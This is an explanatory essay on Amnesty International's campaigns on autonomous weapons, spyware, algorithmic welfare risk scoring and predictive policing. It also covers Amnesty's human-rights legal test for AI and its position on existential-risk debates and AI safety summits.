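# Amnesty International's campaigns on autonomous weapons, surveillance and AI

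## Who does Amnesty's technology work and what standard it applies

Amnesty International is a human rights organisation based in London. The British lawyer Peter Benenson founded it in 1961 to campaign for people whom governments had jailed for their beliefs. It now works across all of international human rights law, the treaties and standards that require states to respect rights such as life, privacy and equality, in peace and in war. Amnesty International says its movement has 10 million people, and most of its money comes from members and individual donors. It campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons and for bans on facial recognition and on automated risk profiling by the state. It also holds that social media platforms and generative AI depend on unlawful data collection.

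### Amnesty Tech

Amnesty Tech, the organisation's programme on technology and human rights, does most of this work. Baker (2022), in *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, traces it to the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 and 2012, in which protesters organised through social media. Amnesty created its first post for technology and human rights in 2012. Tanya O'Carroll, who filled it, had to persuade colleagues to document surveillance as a violation, as they would unlawful detention, because they mostly regarded it as a hazard of the job. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 helped win over senior leadership. O'Carroll and her co-founder, Sherif Elsayed-Ali, promised not to draw on the central budget, so the first money came from Amnesty's German section, which paid for three posts. The Ford Foundation, a large American grant-maker, also became a backer.

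A larger research programme started in 2018, and Amnesty Tech became an independent programme in 2019, according to the website Digital Rights Community. It had 15 staff in 2020 and later 30, according to Damini Satija's author page on the American Civil Liberties Union website. Satija joined Amnesty to set up its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, which investigates how states use automated systems, and now directs all of Amnesty Tech. Other teams cover the large technology companies and children's rights online. Amnesty's national sections also do their own research. The Dutch section has worked for years on risk profiling, in which an authority chooses whom to check by estimating how likely a person or group is to break a rule.

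Amnesty's Security Lab searches phones for traces of spyware and, according to Amnesty International Security Lab's *Our mission*, builds tools that help activists protect themselves. Its best-known case is the Pegasus Project of July 2021. Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a journalists' nonprofit in Paris, had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers apparently selected as being of interest by customers of the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO sells Pegasus, a program that gives its operator access to everything on a phone. Reporters from 17 news organisations worked out whose numbers they were, while the Security Lab examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. The forensic findings do not depend on what the list was, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto,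 reviewed the method and found it sound.

### The legal test

Amnesty International assesses harm from AI against treaties, whereas other discussions often start from ethical principles such as fairness, which each writer can define differently. Its *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a December 2025 handbook for people who investigate government algorithms, gives a practical reason for using treaties: states have already agreed to be bound by them, so campaigners need not wait for a new law on AI. The most important treaty here is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 174 of the UN's 193 member states have ratified.

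Many of the rights in the Covenant are not absolute. A state may interfere with privacy, for example, if the interference passes a four-step test. The test would apply if a welfare office wanted to merge tax, housing and bank records so that software could pick out likely fraudsters.

- **Basis in law.** A published law has to permit the merger, in terms clear enough for people to know what may happen to their data.
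- **Legitimate aim.** Preventing fraud is one.
- **Necessity.** Merging the records has to help in finding fraud, and no less intrusive method would do the job.
- **Proportionality.** The gain has to outweigh the damage to everyone whose records the office merges, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

Governments usually meet the requirement of a legitimate aim. The dispute is usually about necessity and proportionality, which depend on facts that the government holds. Amnesty was arguing about necessity when it objected that data-driven checks accounted for only 30% of fraud investigations in Denmark's benefits system. The figure supports Amnesty's case but doesn't prove it, because those investigations might have found fraud that less intrusive methods would have missed.

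The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, treats any distinction on a ground such as race, sex or religion as discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect" matters for software because a model that never receives a person's ethnicity can still sort people by it through a proxy, meaning seemingly neutral data such as a postcode. Unequal treatment is lawful only where the state can show an objective and reasonable justification. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a democratic society cannot justify a difference in treatment that rests decisively on ethnic origin.

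Human rights treaties bind states, so Amnesty holds companies to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles give companies a duty of due diligence, which means they should look for ways their products and suppliers may harm people's rights, prevent or reduce that harm, account for what they did and help repair the damage. Amnesty applies this along the whole supply chain, so a firm that rents servers to the maker of a discriminatory fraud detector shares the duty. The Principles are not law, but the EU wrote a version of them into law with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. Amnesty International's *Annual Report* of April 2026 recounts that the European Parliament voted in November 2025 to cut the directive's scope severely.

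Amnesty applied this reasoning to machine learning in the Toronto Declaration, which it wrote with the digital rights group Access Now and launched in May 2018. The declaration starts from the right to equality. It calls on states to assess a system's likely effects before buying or building it and to keep checking once it is in use. States should also disclose where they use machine learning and give people an effective remedy when things go wrong. They should avoid "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot hold to account, and never use them where the stakes are high. Companies should look for discriminatory outcomes, act on them and publish what they did. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they should not deploy the system. The declaration is not binding, but it treats bias as a possible breach of law for which somebody has to answer, whereas engineers tend to treat it as a defect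 to measure and correct.

Amnesty's demands have since moved towards prohibition. In *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an Amnesty Tech essay of early 2024, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman argue that bans must stay available for systems "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", however accurate those systems are. A ban presupposes that every use of a system would fail the four-part test, which assesses only one measure in one setting. The natural argument for that conclusion is based on proportionality. A system that scans or scores everybody in order to find a few people intrudes on so many others that better accuracy cannot justify it. Much of the dispute over facial recognition and risk profiling is about whether this argument holds for every use that Amnesty wants to outlaw.

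### How Amnesty gathers evidence

Applying the test requires facts that governments seldom publish. Amnesty International's *Global*, the press release for the toolkit, lists investigations in nine countries and territories from which the toolkit draws its methods. Amnesty International recommends approaching officials first, where that is safe, and then sending many freedom of information requests. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 in the early stages of its series on welfare algorithms. A request about a particular system covers its documentation, code and data, including sample inputs and outputs and any assessment of its effect on equality. In some countries, affected people can also demand a copy of the data an agency holds on them.

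Agencies often refuse to give researchers access to their systems. Denmark's benefits agency gave Amnesty interviews but turned down a joint audit of its algorithms, and agencies that bought their software from a company often cite commercial secrecy. Researchers can then ask for only the system's outcomes. A technical audit can use these to compare, for example, how often the system flags migrants and citizens, and how often those flags are wrong for each group.

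Amnesty treats testimony as central to every investigation, and holds that researchers can identify harm even without access to the system. That seems right about harm but less so about its cause. Someone who loses a benefit seldom knows whether an algorithm or a clerk selected them, and interviews show what can happen but not how often. Amnesty also advises researchers to decide what change they want before they design a project, and to consider opportunities for advocacy when they choose a case. This is sensible for a campaign, but it means the published cases are not a representative sample of government algorithms, so readers cannot use them to estimate what share of such systems do harm.

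Crowdsourcing can supply some of the missing numbers. For Troll Patrol, a 2018 study with the company Element AI, more than 6,500 volunteers helped label 288,000 tweets that mentioned 778 women politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States. The study estimated that 7.1% of the tweets mentioning these women in 2017, or about 1.1 million, were abusive or problematic.

Amnesty relies heavily on witnesses, which made its use of AI-generated images in 2023 awkward. Its Norwegian section used them to illustrate posts about police violence during Colombia's 2021 protests. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in a Colombian flag with its colours in the wrong order. Photojournalists objected that real photographs of the protests existed, and critics warned that invented pictures would make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. Amnesty told the Guardian that it had wanted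 to protect protesters from retaliation and had labelled the images as AI-made. It removed them, and Erika Guevara Rosas, then its Americas director, said it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims. The worry about retaliation was reasonable, but blurring the faces in real photographs would have done much to address it.

### Safety summits and existential risk

Amnesty mostly campaigns on AI risks whose victims it can already identify: people who lose benefits or come under police suspicion because of a score, protesters identified by cameras, users whose data companies collect, and communities that suffer when platforms spread hatred. Its April 2026 annual report adds the environmental damage around data centres and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. These concerns do not include human extinction, and Amnesty has at times argued against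 others giving it much attention.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its reply, *Global* (2023), Amnesty International conceded that nobody can predict all the harm AI may do, and pointed to extensive evidence that marginalised communities are the most likely to suffer it. Amnesty's tone was sharper by November, when the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a statement from Amnesty International (2023), Satija warned against letting "speculative discourses" about existential threats lead the summit at the expense of people AI was already hurting. The week before, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters.

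David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of the Algorithmic Accountability Lab set out the complaint more fully in the PoliticsHome article *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They welcomed the declaration's references to rights, but wrote that no human rights group had been present and that the agenda followed the technology industry's account of AI. They feared that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would concentrate on "frontier models", the most capable systems, and on technical tests that did not assess human rights.

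At later summits, Amnesty objected more to the lack of binding rules. Before the Paris meeting of February 2025, Amnesty International (2025) urged governments not to let corporate interests sway them, and Banerji and Satija (2025), in *AI as Double Speak for Austerity*, drew attention to the automation of public services. When the New Delhi summit closed a year later, Guevara Rosas said in Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) that the summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protections. The record supports her on this point, since the summits have produced declarations and voluntary commitments but no binding rule.

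Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's Secretary General since 2021, has described much the same risks in grander terms. In a statement from Amnesty International (2024), she called unregulated technologies "an enormous threat to us all" because people could use them to "discriminate, disinform and divide". In Amnesty International's *Davos* (2025), she said there was nothing intelligent about letting machines decide to kill people. Neither remark is about AI escaping human control in general.

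Amnesty kept the same position in its annual report of April 2026, which calls for binding regulation and a ban on AI systems that are incompatible with international human rights law, and does not mention existential risk from AI. The accompanying essay, *Secretary General Agnès Callamard's reflections on the state of human rights* (Callamard, 2026), touches on AI only through a UN vote on autonomous weapons. Amnesty then added to the list of things it wanted stopped. In May, Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) called on states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems whose makers had relied on unlawful web scraping. In June, Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk profiling, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), also from June, calls for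 an end to the supply of AI for the "military kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, went further in September 2026, when he told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He asked for international red lines and for independent verification of AI safety in place of companies' own reports, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

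Amnesty has sound practical reasons to emphasise existing harms. Human rights law usually deals with a victim, a measure that harmed them and somebody responsible for it. Amnesty's investigators know how to find all three, but they have no special skill in judging what future models might do. Few other organisations of Amnesty's size speak for people who have lost an income because of a faulty risk score.

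The stronger claim, that talk of existential risk comes at the expense of present victims, has less evidence behind it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of it in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public opinion, so Amnesty could still be right about the effect on a summit's agenda. But the idea that such warnings simply serve the industry fits badly with Türk's demands, which include independent verification. The Next Web observes that companies have resisted this part most consistently.

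Human rights law also addresses future threats. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee held that the right to life obliges states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats, and it discussed climate change and weapons of mass destruction under that right. Amnesty reasons this way about fossil fuels, and Nolan and colleagues wrote of protecting people from "the present and future harms of AI". Amnesty's own standard would therefore let it treat a loss of human control over AI as a human rights question if the threat is foreseeable enough. Whether it is foreseeable enough is a dispute about evidence, and calling the threat "speculative" does not settle it. Amnesty already argues for prevention in the case of autonomous weapons, where it wants states to prohibit certain machines before their use becomes routine.

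## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Amnesty defines an autonomous weapons system as a weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, without an immediate human command. Once someone switches it on, its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Amnesty campaigns against these weapons as part of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants new international law on them. The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013, and it describes Amnesty as a co-founder and steering committee member.

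Amnesty International raised autonomous weapons with the UN Human Rights Council in 2014, and its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, calls Amnesty a member of the campaign. Some press coverage dates Amnesty's support later. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reported it as news in August 2018.

Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross had already written about autonomous weapons on the battlefield, so Amnesty's 2015 briefing concentrated on the police. Rasha Abdul Rahim, then an arms control campaigner at Amnesty and later its adviser on AI, was in Geneva when it came out. In the accompanying press release, *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk*, she complained that governments were starting to take the military problem seriously but were overlooking the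 likelihood of police use.

### The argument about policing

In war, soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters because of who they are, but whether police may use force depends on what a particular person is doing at that moment. Under the UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, officers should try non-violent means first and then use the least harmful force that will work. They may fire at someone only against a grave threat, such as an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

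According to the 2015 briefing, a machine would have to meet these standards by judging how imminent a threat was, identifying who posed it, trying to talk that person down, choosing among several kinds of force and noticing when somebody wanted to surrender. Amnesty International considered this close to impossible without human control.

Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, also argues that a machine with preset responses cannot keep reassessing a situation, which the law requires officers to do. A machine that adapts to subtle cues could reassess, but its behaviour would be unpredictable, and Amnesty holds that this would put it outside "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 coined that phrase, which has no agreed legal definition. It means roughly that a person understands and commands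 a weapon well enough to judge each use of force and answer for it.

Suppose the police program a drone to fire tear gas at a crowd when more than fifty people cross a cordon. People might cross because they are charging the police or because they are fleeing a fire. The drone would release the gas in either case. An officer on the spot could see why they were crossing, shout a warning, check that the crowd had a way out, and hold off if people began to leave.

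If the police replaced the rule with a model trained to recognise hostile crowds from movement and sound, it might handle the fire better, but the commander could no longer say beforehand what would trigger it. Human Rights Watch expects such systems to have difficulty telling peaceful protesters from violent ones, and the two often stand side by side in a crowd.

The dilemma works well against a drone that acts alone, but less well against designs that leave a person some control. For example, an officer might have ten seconds to cancel each release. Whether that counts as meaningful control depends on what the officer can see and how many drones they are watching, and Amnesty gives no threshold. Unpredictability is also a matter of degree. Human officers are unpredictable too, and engineers could test a model on thousands of recorded crowds and compare its mistakes with those officers make.

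The 2015 case relied partly on a forecast that software able to do police work lawfully was extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. That forecast looks less safe now that AI systems can describe a scene and talk to the people in it. The 2024 submission relies more on the principle that only a human being can decide to use force, and that a machine making this decision violates the dignity of the person it targets. Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the related idea of reducing a person to data on which a machine then acts. Better software cannot refute the argument from principle, but people who don't share the principle will want to know why being gassed by mistake is any better for a protester when a human being makes the decision.

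Amnesty's other main point is about accountability. Under the Basic Principles, senior officers are responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it. Nobody can put a machine on trial, and Amnesty argues that neither its programmers nor its commanders could foresee what it would do. This seems overstated, because a court could judge a commander reckless for choosing to release a weapon that he knows he cannot predict. The state would also be answerable.

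Amnesty's own evidence also shows how little a human operator may help. The 2015 briefing describes American drone strikes in Pakistan, where people controlled every strike and the United States opened none of the investigations Amnesty had requested. In 2018 Abdul Rahim pointed to Israeli drones, which she called semi-autonomous, that had fired tear gas at protesters in Gaza. If an operator ordered each release, the drones fall outside Amnesty's later definition, and human control did not protect the protesters from the gas.

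### A treaty that covers the police

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Article 1(2) excludes "situations of internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots" because they are not armed conflicts. A CCW protocol could therefore forbid an army to use a weapon in war but leave police free to use it on demonstrators. The gap is widest for tear gas, which the law already bars from the battlefield but allows police to use in some circumstances, so a protocol for armed conflict would have little effect on tear-gas drones.

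The exclusion is only a default, because when states amended Article 1 in 2001, they allowed later protocols to set a different scope. That would require every participating state to agree. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others instead weakened the text that an expert group adopted in September 2026. They narrowed its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, and removed references to ethics, predictability and explainability. Before these cuts, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called for adding references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people.

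Amnesty's 2024 submission proposes a treaty for both war and policing, with four parts:

- a ban on systems that by their nature nobody can use with meaningful human control;
- a ban on "anti-personnel" systems, meaning those that the presence of a human triggers or that use human characteristics to pick out targets;
- regulation of all other autonomous weapons;
- a positive duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

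The second ban would keep these weapons from the police without mentioning the police, because they use weapons almost exclusively against people. It would cover the tear-gas drone whether the drone followed a fixed rule or a learned model, so nobody would have to decide how predictable the model was. A police system that automatically brought down stray drones over an airport would come under the third part, because its targets are objects.

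In 2015 Amnesty asked for a complete pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, both lethal and "less-lethal", with a moratorium as the fallback. Its position has changed less than it appears, because its definition of autonomous weapons has also changed. The earlier briefing defined them as weapons that select and attack targets without effective or meaningful human control, which was the feature Amnesty objected to. The 2024 definition covers any system that applies force on the basis of sensor inputs, including missile defences that most armies consider indispensable, and Amnesty asks states to ban only some of these systems. Many governments and campaigners favour the same structure, which Future of Life Institute (2024), a guide for diplomats from an American campaign group, calls a "two tier approach".

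### Existing law and the military case for autonomy

The American and Russian governments hold that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever the weapon. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with that law.

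Some states add that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires the protocol's members to check whether a new weapon is lawful. The 2015 briefing responds that few countries were known to have a formal review procedure, that those with one often kept the results secret, and that the reviews don't cover policing.

Amnesty is campaigning for a treaty even though it considers police use of autonomous weapons "inherently unlawful" under existing law. For policing, a treaty would therefore mostly clarify the rule and make it harder to evade. This would still be useful because the Basic Principles are not themselves a treaty, although Amnesty argues that their core provisions reflect binding law.

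The military case for autonomy is stronger. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, as both sides in Ukraine have found, but a drone that can complete the attack by itself still works. Armies also want to risk fewer soldiers. Some supporters expect autonomy to protect civilians as well. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself and doesn't feel fear or anger.

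Amnesty's proposed treaty would regulate missile defences rather than ban them, and might do the same for a drone that homes in on a tank. It would forbid drones from picking out soldiers on foot, even if tests showed that the drones hit fewer civilians than human gunners do. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, defends such a ban in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), saying that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

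Anyone who cares mainly about the number of dead civilians will find this hard to accept, and militaries hold most of the evidence that could settle which weapon kills fewer of them. But the case for using these weapons in war doesn't apply to demonstrations. In war a machine may only need to recognise a lawful kind of target, which is much easier than judging whether a particular protester poses a threat that justifies force.

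### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

CCW members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch. They decide by consensus, so in practice each of the 128 parties has a veto. According to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, the December 2021 review conference failed to agree on any step towards new law after opposition from states including Russia and the United States.

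Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023, it passed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect views, and Amnesty sent its submission in response. A 2024 resolution opened informal talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots (2024) welcomed the talks because they admitted states outside the CCW and left room for human rights concerns, but complained that a few states had kept a negotiating mandate out of the resolution. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution urging the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation".

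Support for a treaty grew during 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross had asked states to conclude one by that year. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the CCW draft at the start of a session in March and more than 70 at the end. In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for the latest resolution on autonomous weapons. The same month, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

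The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

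The most detailed account of the last night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The proposal had been to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To keep Russia and the United States on board, its supporters accepted "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

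States therefore have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force they have not settled. The word "elaborate" may matter less than campaigners suggest. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while this one doesn't commit states to a binding text or to any prohibition, and any party can still block the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

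The critical reactions in press reports came from organisations other than Amnesty. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Amnesty had set out its view on 12 November, before the conference, in a joint appeal with Human Rights Watch and the coalition. Amnesty International's *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) quotes Julia Duchrow, head of its German section, who said that countries were already developing, testing and in some cases using these weapons. She wanted binding rules before the weapons became established in military practice. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) quotes an Amnesty programme director who likewise asked for "meaningful constraints"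 now.

States that want a treaty sooner have two routes outside the CCW. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or a group of governments could write a treaty on their own, as Canada, Norway and others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions in 2008. Negotiations by either route could cover policing from the start, so Amnesty has more reason than most of its allies to prefer them to the CCW.

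The drawback is that the main military powers would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. Supporters reply that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that refuse to sign. The ICRC (2026) prefers to cite a success inside the CCW, the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before they were widely used. That precedent is weaker than it first appears, because blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that armies could easily do without, while autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon.

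### Target lists in Gaza and Google's pledge

Much of the public alarm about military AI concerns software that none of these treaty texts was mainly written to control. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its tools as databases that help analysts.

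Software of this kind recommends a target and a person then orders the attack, so it falls outside Amnesty's definition of an autonomous weapon, however brief the person's check. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) makes the same distinction. It places autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, but lists Israel's operations in Gaza and American ones in Iran under "military AI more broadly". If officers approve names in 20 seconds, though, the human control that campaigners want to preserve can be close to worthless, and a ban on weapons that act without a command would not cover this practice. A general duty of meaningful human control, the fourth part of Amnesty's proposal, might cover it if states wrote the duty broadly enough.

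Amnesty has instead put pressure on suppliers. In September 2025 it named the American software company Palantir among 15 companies that it accused of contributing to Israel's unlawful occupation, genocide or other crimes under international law. The joint statement of June 2026 calls for an end to the supply of AI for the "military kill chain", which covers both weapons and software that recommends targets. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove how autonomous a system is, but it does require evidence of what a company's product was used for, which armies rarely disclose.

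In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google voluntarily promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Amnesty called the decision shameful and urged Google to reverse it, warning that AI could contribute to surveillance and killing on a vast scale.

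Google's argument depends on democratic governments using the technology lawfully, and Amnesty disputes that the United States has done so in its drone strikes. The old pledge also had limits, since it did not stop Google from signing a large cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government in 2021, and Google needed nobody's consent to withdraw the pledge.

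## Risk scores in welfare and policing

For years, benefit offices, tax authorities and police forces have used software to rank people so that officials can act on the rankings. Amnesty's best-documented case is from the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of what they pay for childcare, up to 96% for those on the lowest incomes. The state pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International did not have the model itself, so its report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked from an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, parliamentary papers and letters from the government.

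The model contained several dozen risk factors, and each one that an application met added one or more points to its risk score. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch citizenship scored higher. The tax authorities had developed the model from past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. A self-learning element also let the scoring change with experience, without a programmer rewriting it. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could not see why the model had picked them.

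Payments stopped once the model selected a family. The official could then label the parents as fraudsters, however small the mistake. Over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare fees, the authorities could reclaim everything the family had received, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer. If they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Some families lost their homes. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud, so they had a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct.

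The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, and that the model processed no data on race or ethnicity. It added that the data protection authority had not found that officials stopped benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answered that the discrimination happened in the selection, before any official opened the file. That seems right, since legal residents qualified for the benefit regardless of nationality.

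Amnesty's further claim, that the nationality factor also discriminated by ethnicity, is less well supported. The factor put Germans and Ghanaians in the same group and added no points to the risk score of a Dutch citizen of Moroccan descent. Amnesty has stronger evidence of ethnic profiling in officials' manual checks. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

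Amnesty attributes only part of the harm to the algorithm. Rules that imposed five-figure debts over a missing signature would have ruined families no matter how the authorities selected them.

The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the injustice unprecedented. The cabinet resigned the following month, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation.

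Amnesty also wanted compulsory human rights assessments of government algorithms and a binding ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud or crime. In March 2024 it concluded that the Dutch government still had no effective and binding measures against ethnic profiling, as reported in NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024).

### Denmark, France and Sweden

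Investigators in the other European cases had different kinds of access, and the strength of their evidence varies accordingly.

Amnesty did its own research in Denmark for *Coded Injustice* (November 2024), which examines Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out most benefits, and ATP, the company that helps administer them. Together they link records on millions of residents, including their income, health, housing and family relationships. Their models look for "unusual" living arrangements, which might reveal an undeclared partner, and for ties abroad such as foreign property. Amnesty objected that several generations often share a home in migrant families, so a model that treats this as unusual would direct suspicion at them. According to Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system*, Amnesty wanted the authorities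 to halt the system, which it said also put people with disabilities and people on low incomes at risk.

Udbetaling Danmark had refused a joint audit, so Amnesty had no data on whom the agency's models flagged. Amnesty could therefore show how the models might discriminate but not how much they did. The agency rejected Amnesty's view that the system probably amounted to "social scoring", which EU law forbids.

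In 2023 Amnesty's partner La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained source code for the model that France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has used since 2010. The model gives every recipient of family and housing benefits a score between 0 and 1, and a score near 1 makes an investigation more likely. Being unemployed, having a low income, living in a deprived neighbourhood and working while disabled all raise the score. About 32 million people live in households that receive these benefits.

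In October 2024, Amnesty and 14 other organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system. Ten more organisations joined later. CNAF published the code of its current model in January 2026, which the coalition welcomed but called insufficient. The coalition had obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by its account, recognised the discriminatory effects. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) reports no ruling.

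CNAF uses its model to find overpayments and errors as well as fraud. People whose work and income change often are more likely to receive the wrong amount, so a high score for a poor household may be an accurate prediction. The court would still have to decide whether the state may concentrate its checks on the poor because its own rules are hard for them to follow.

The Swedish evidence is the strongest because it includes data on the people whom the Social Insurance Agency's model selected for investigation. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed this data with Amnesty's support. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without degrees. The agency said the system complied with Swedish law. Sweden's data protection authority then opened an inquiry, and the agency suspended the system in November 2025.

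Serbia's Social Card, a register introduced in 2022, combines data from several government databases to check who qualifies for social assistance. Amnesty reported in 2023 that inaccurate records had caused people to lose their support, and that Roma and people with disabilities were among the worst affected.

### Predictive policing

Amnesty's February 2025 report *Automated Racism* found, through freedom of information requests, that almost three-quarters of British police forces tried to predict crime. It counted 32 forces that forecast where crime would happen and 11 that assessed how likely particular people were to offend. It argued that both methods send the police back to the communities they already watch most closely. Officers record more offences where they patrol more, and those records feed the next forecast.

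The National Police Chiefs' Council defended targeted patrols as an effective deterrent, and some evidence supports this. In 2019, the criminologist Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and found that concentrating police on small high-crime areas generally reduced crime. But their review does not show that forecasting software chooses the areas better than a map of last year's offences would, and it does not support scoring individuals.

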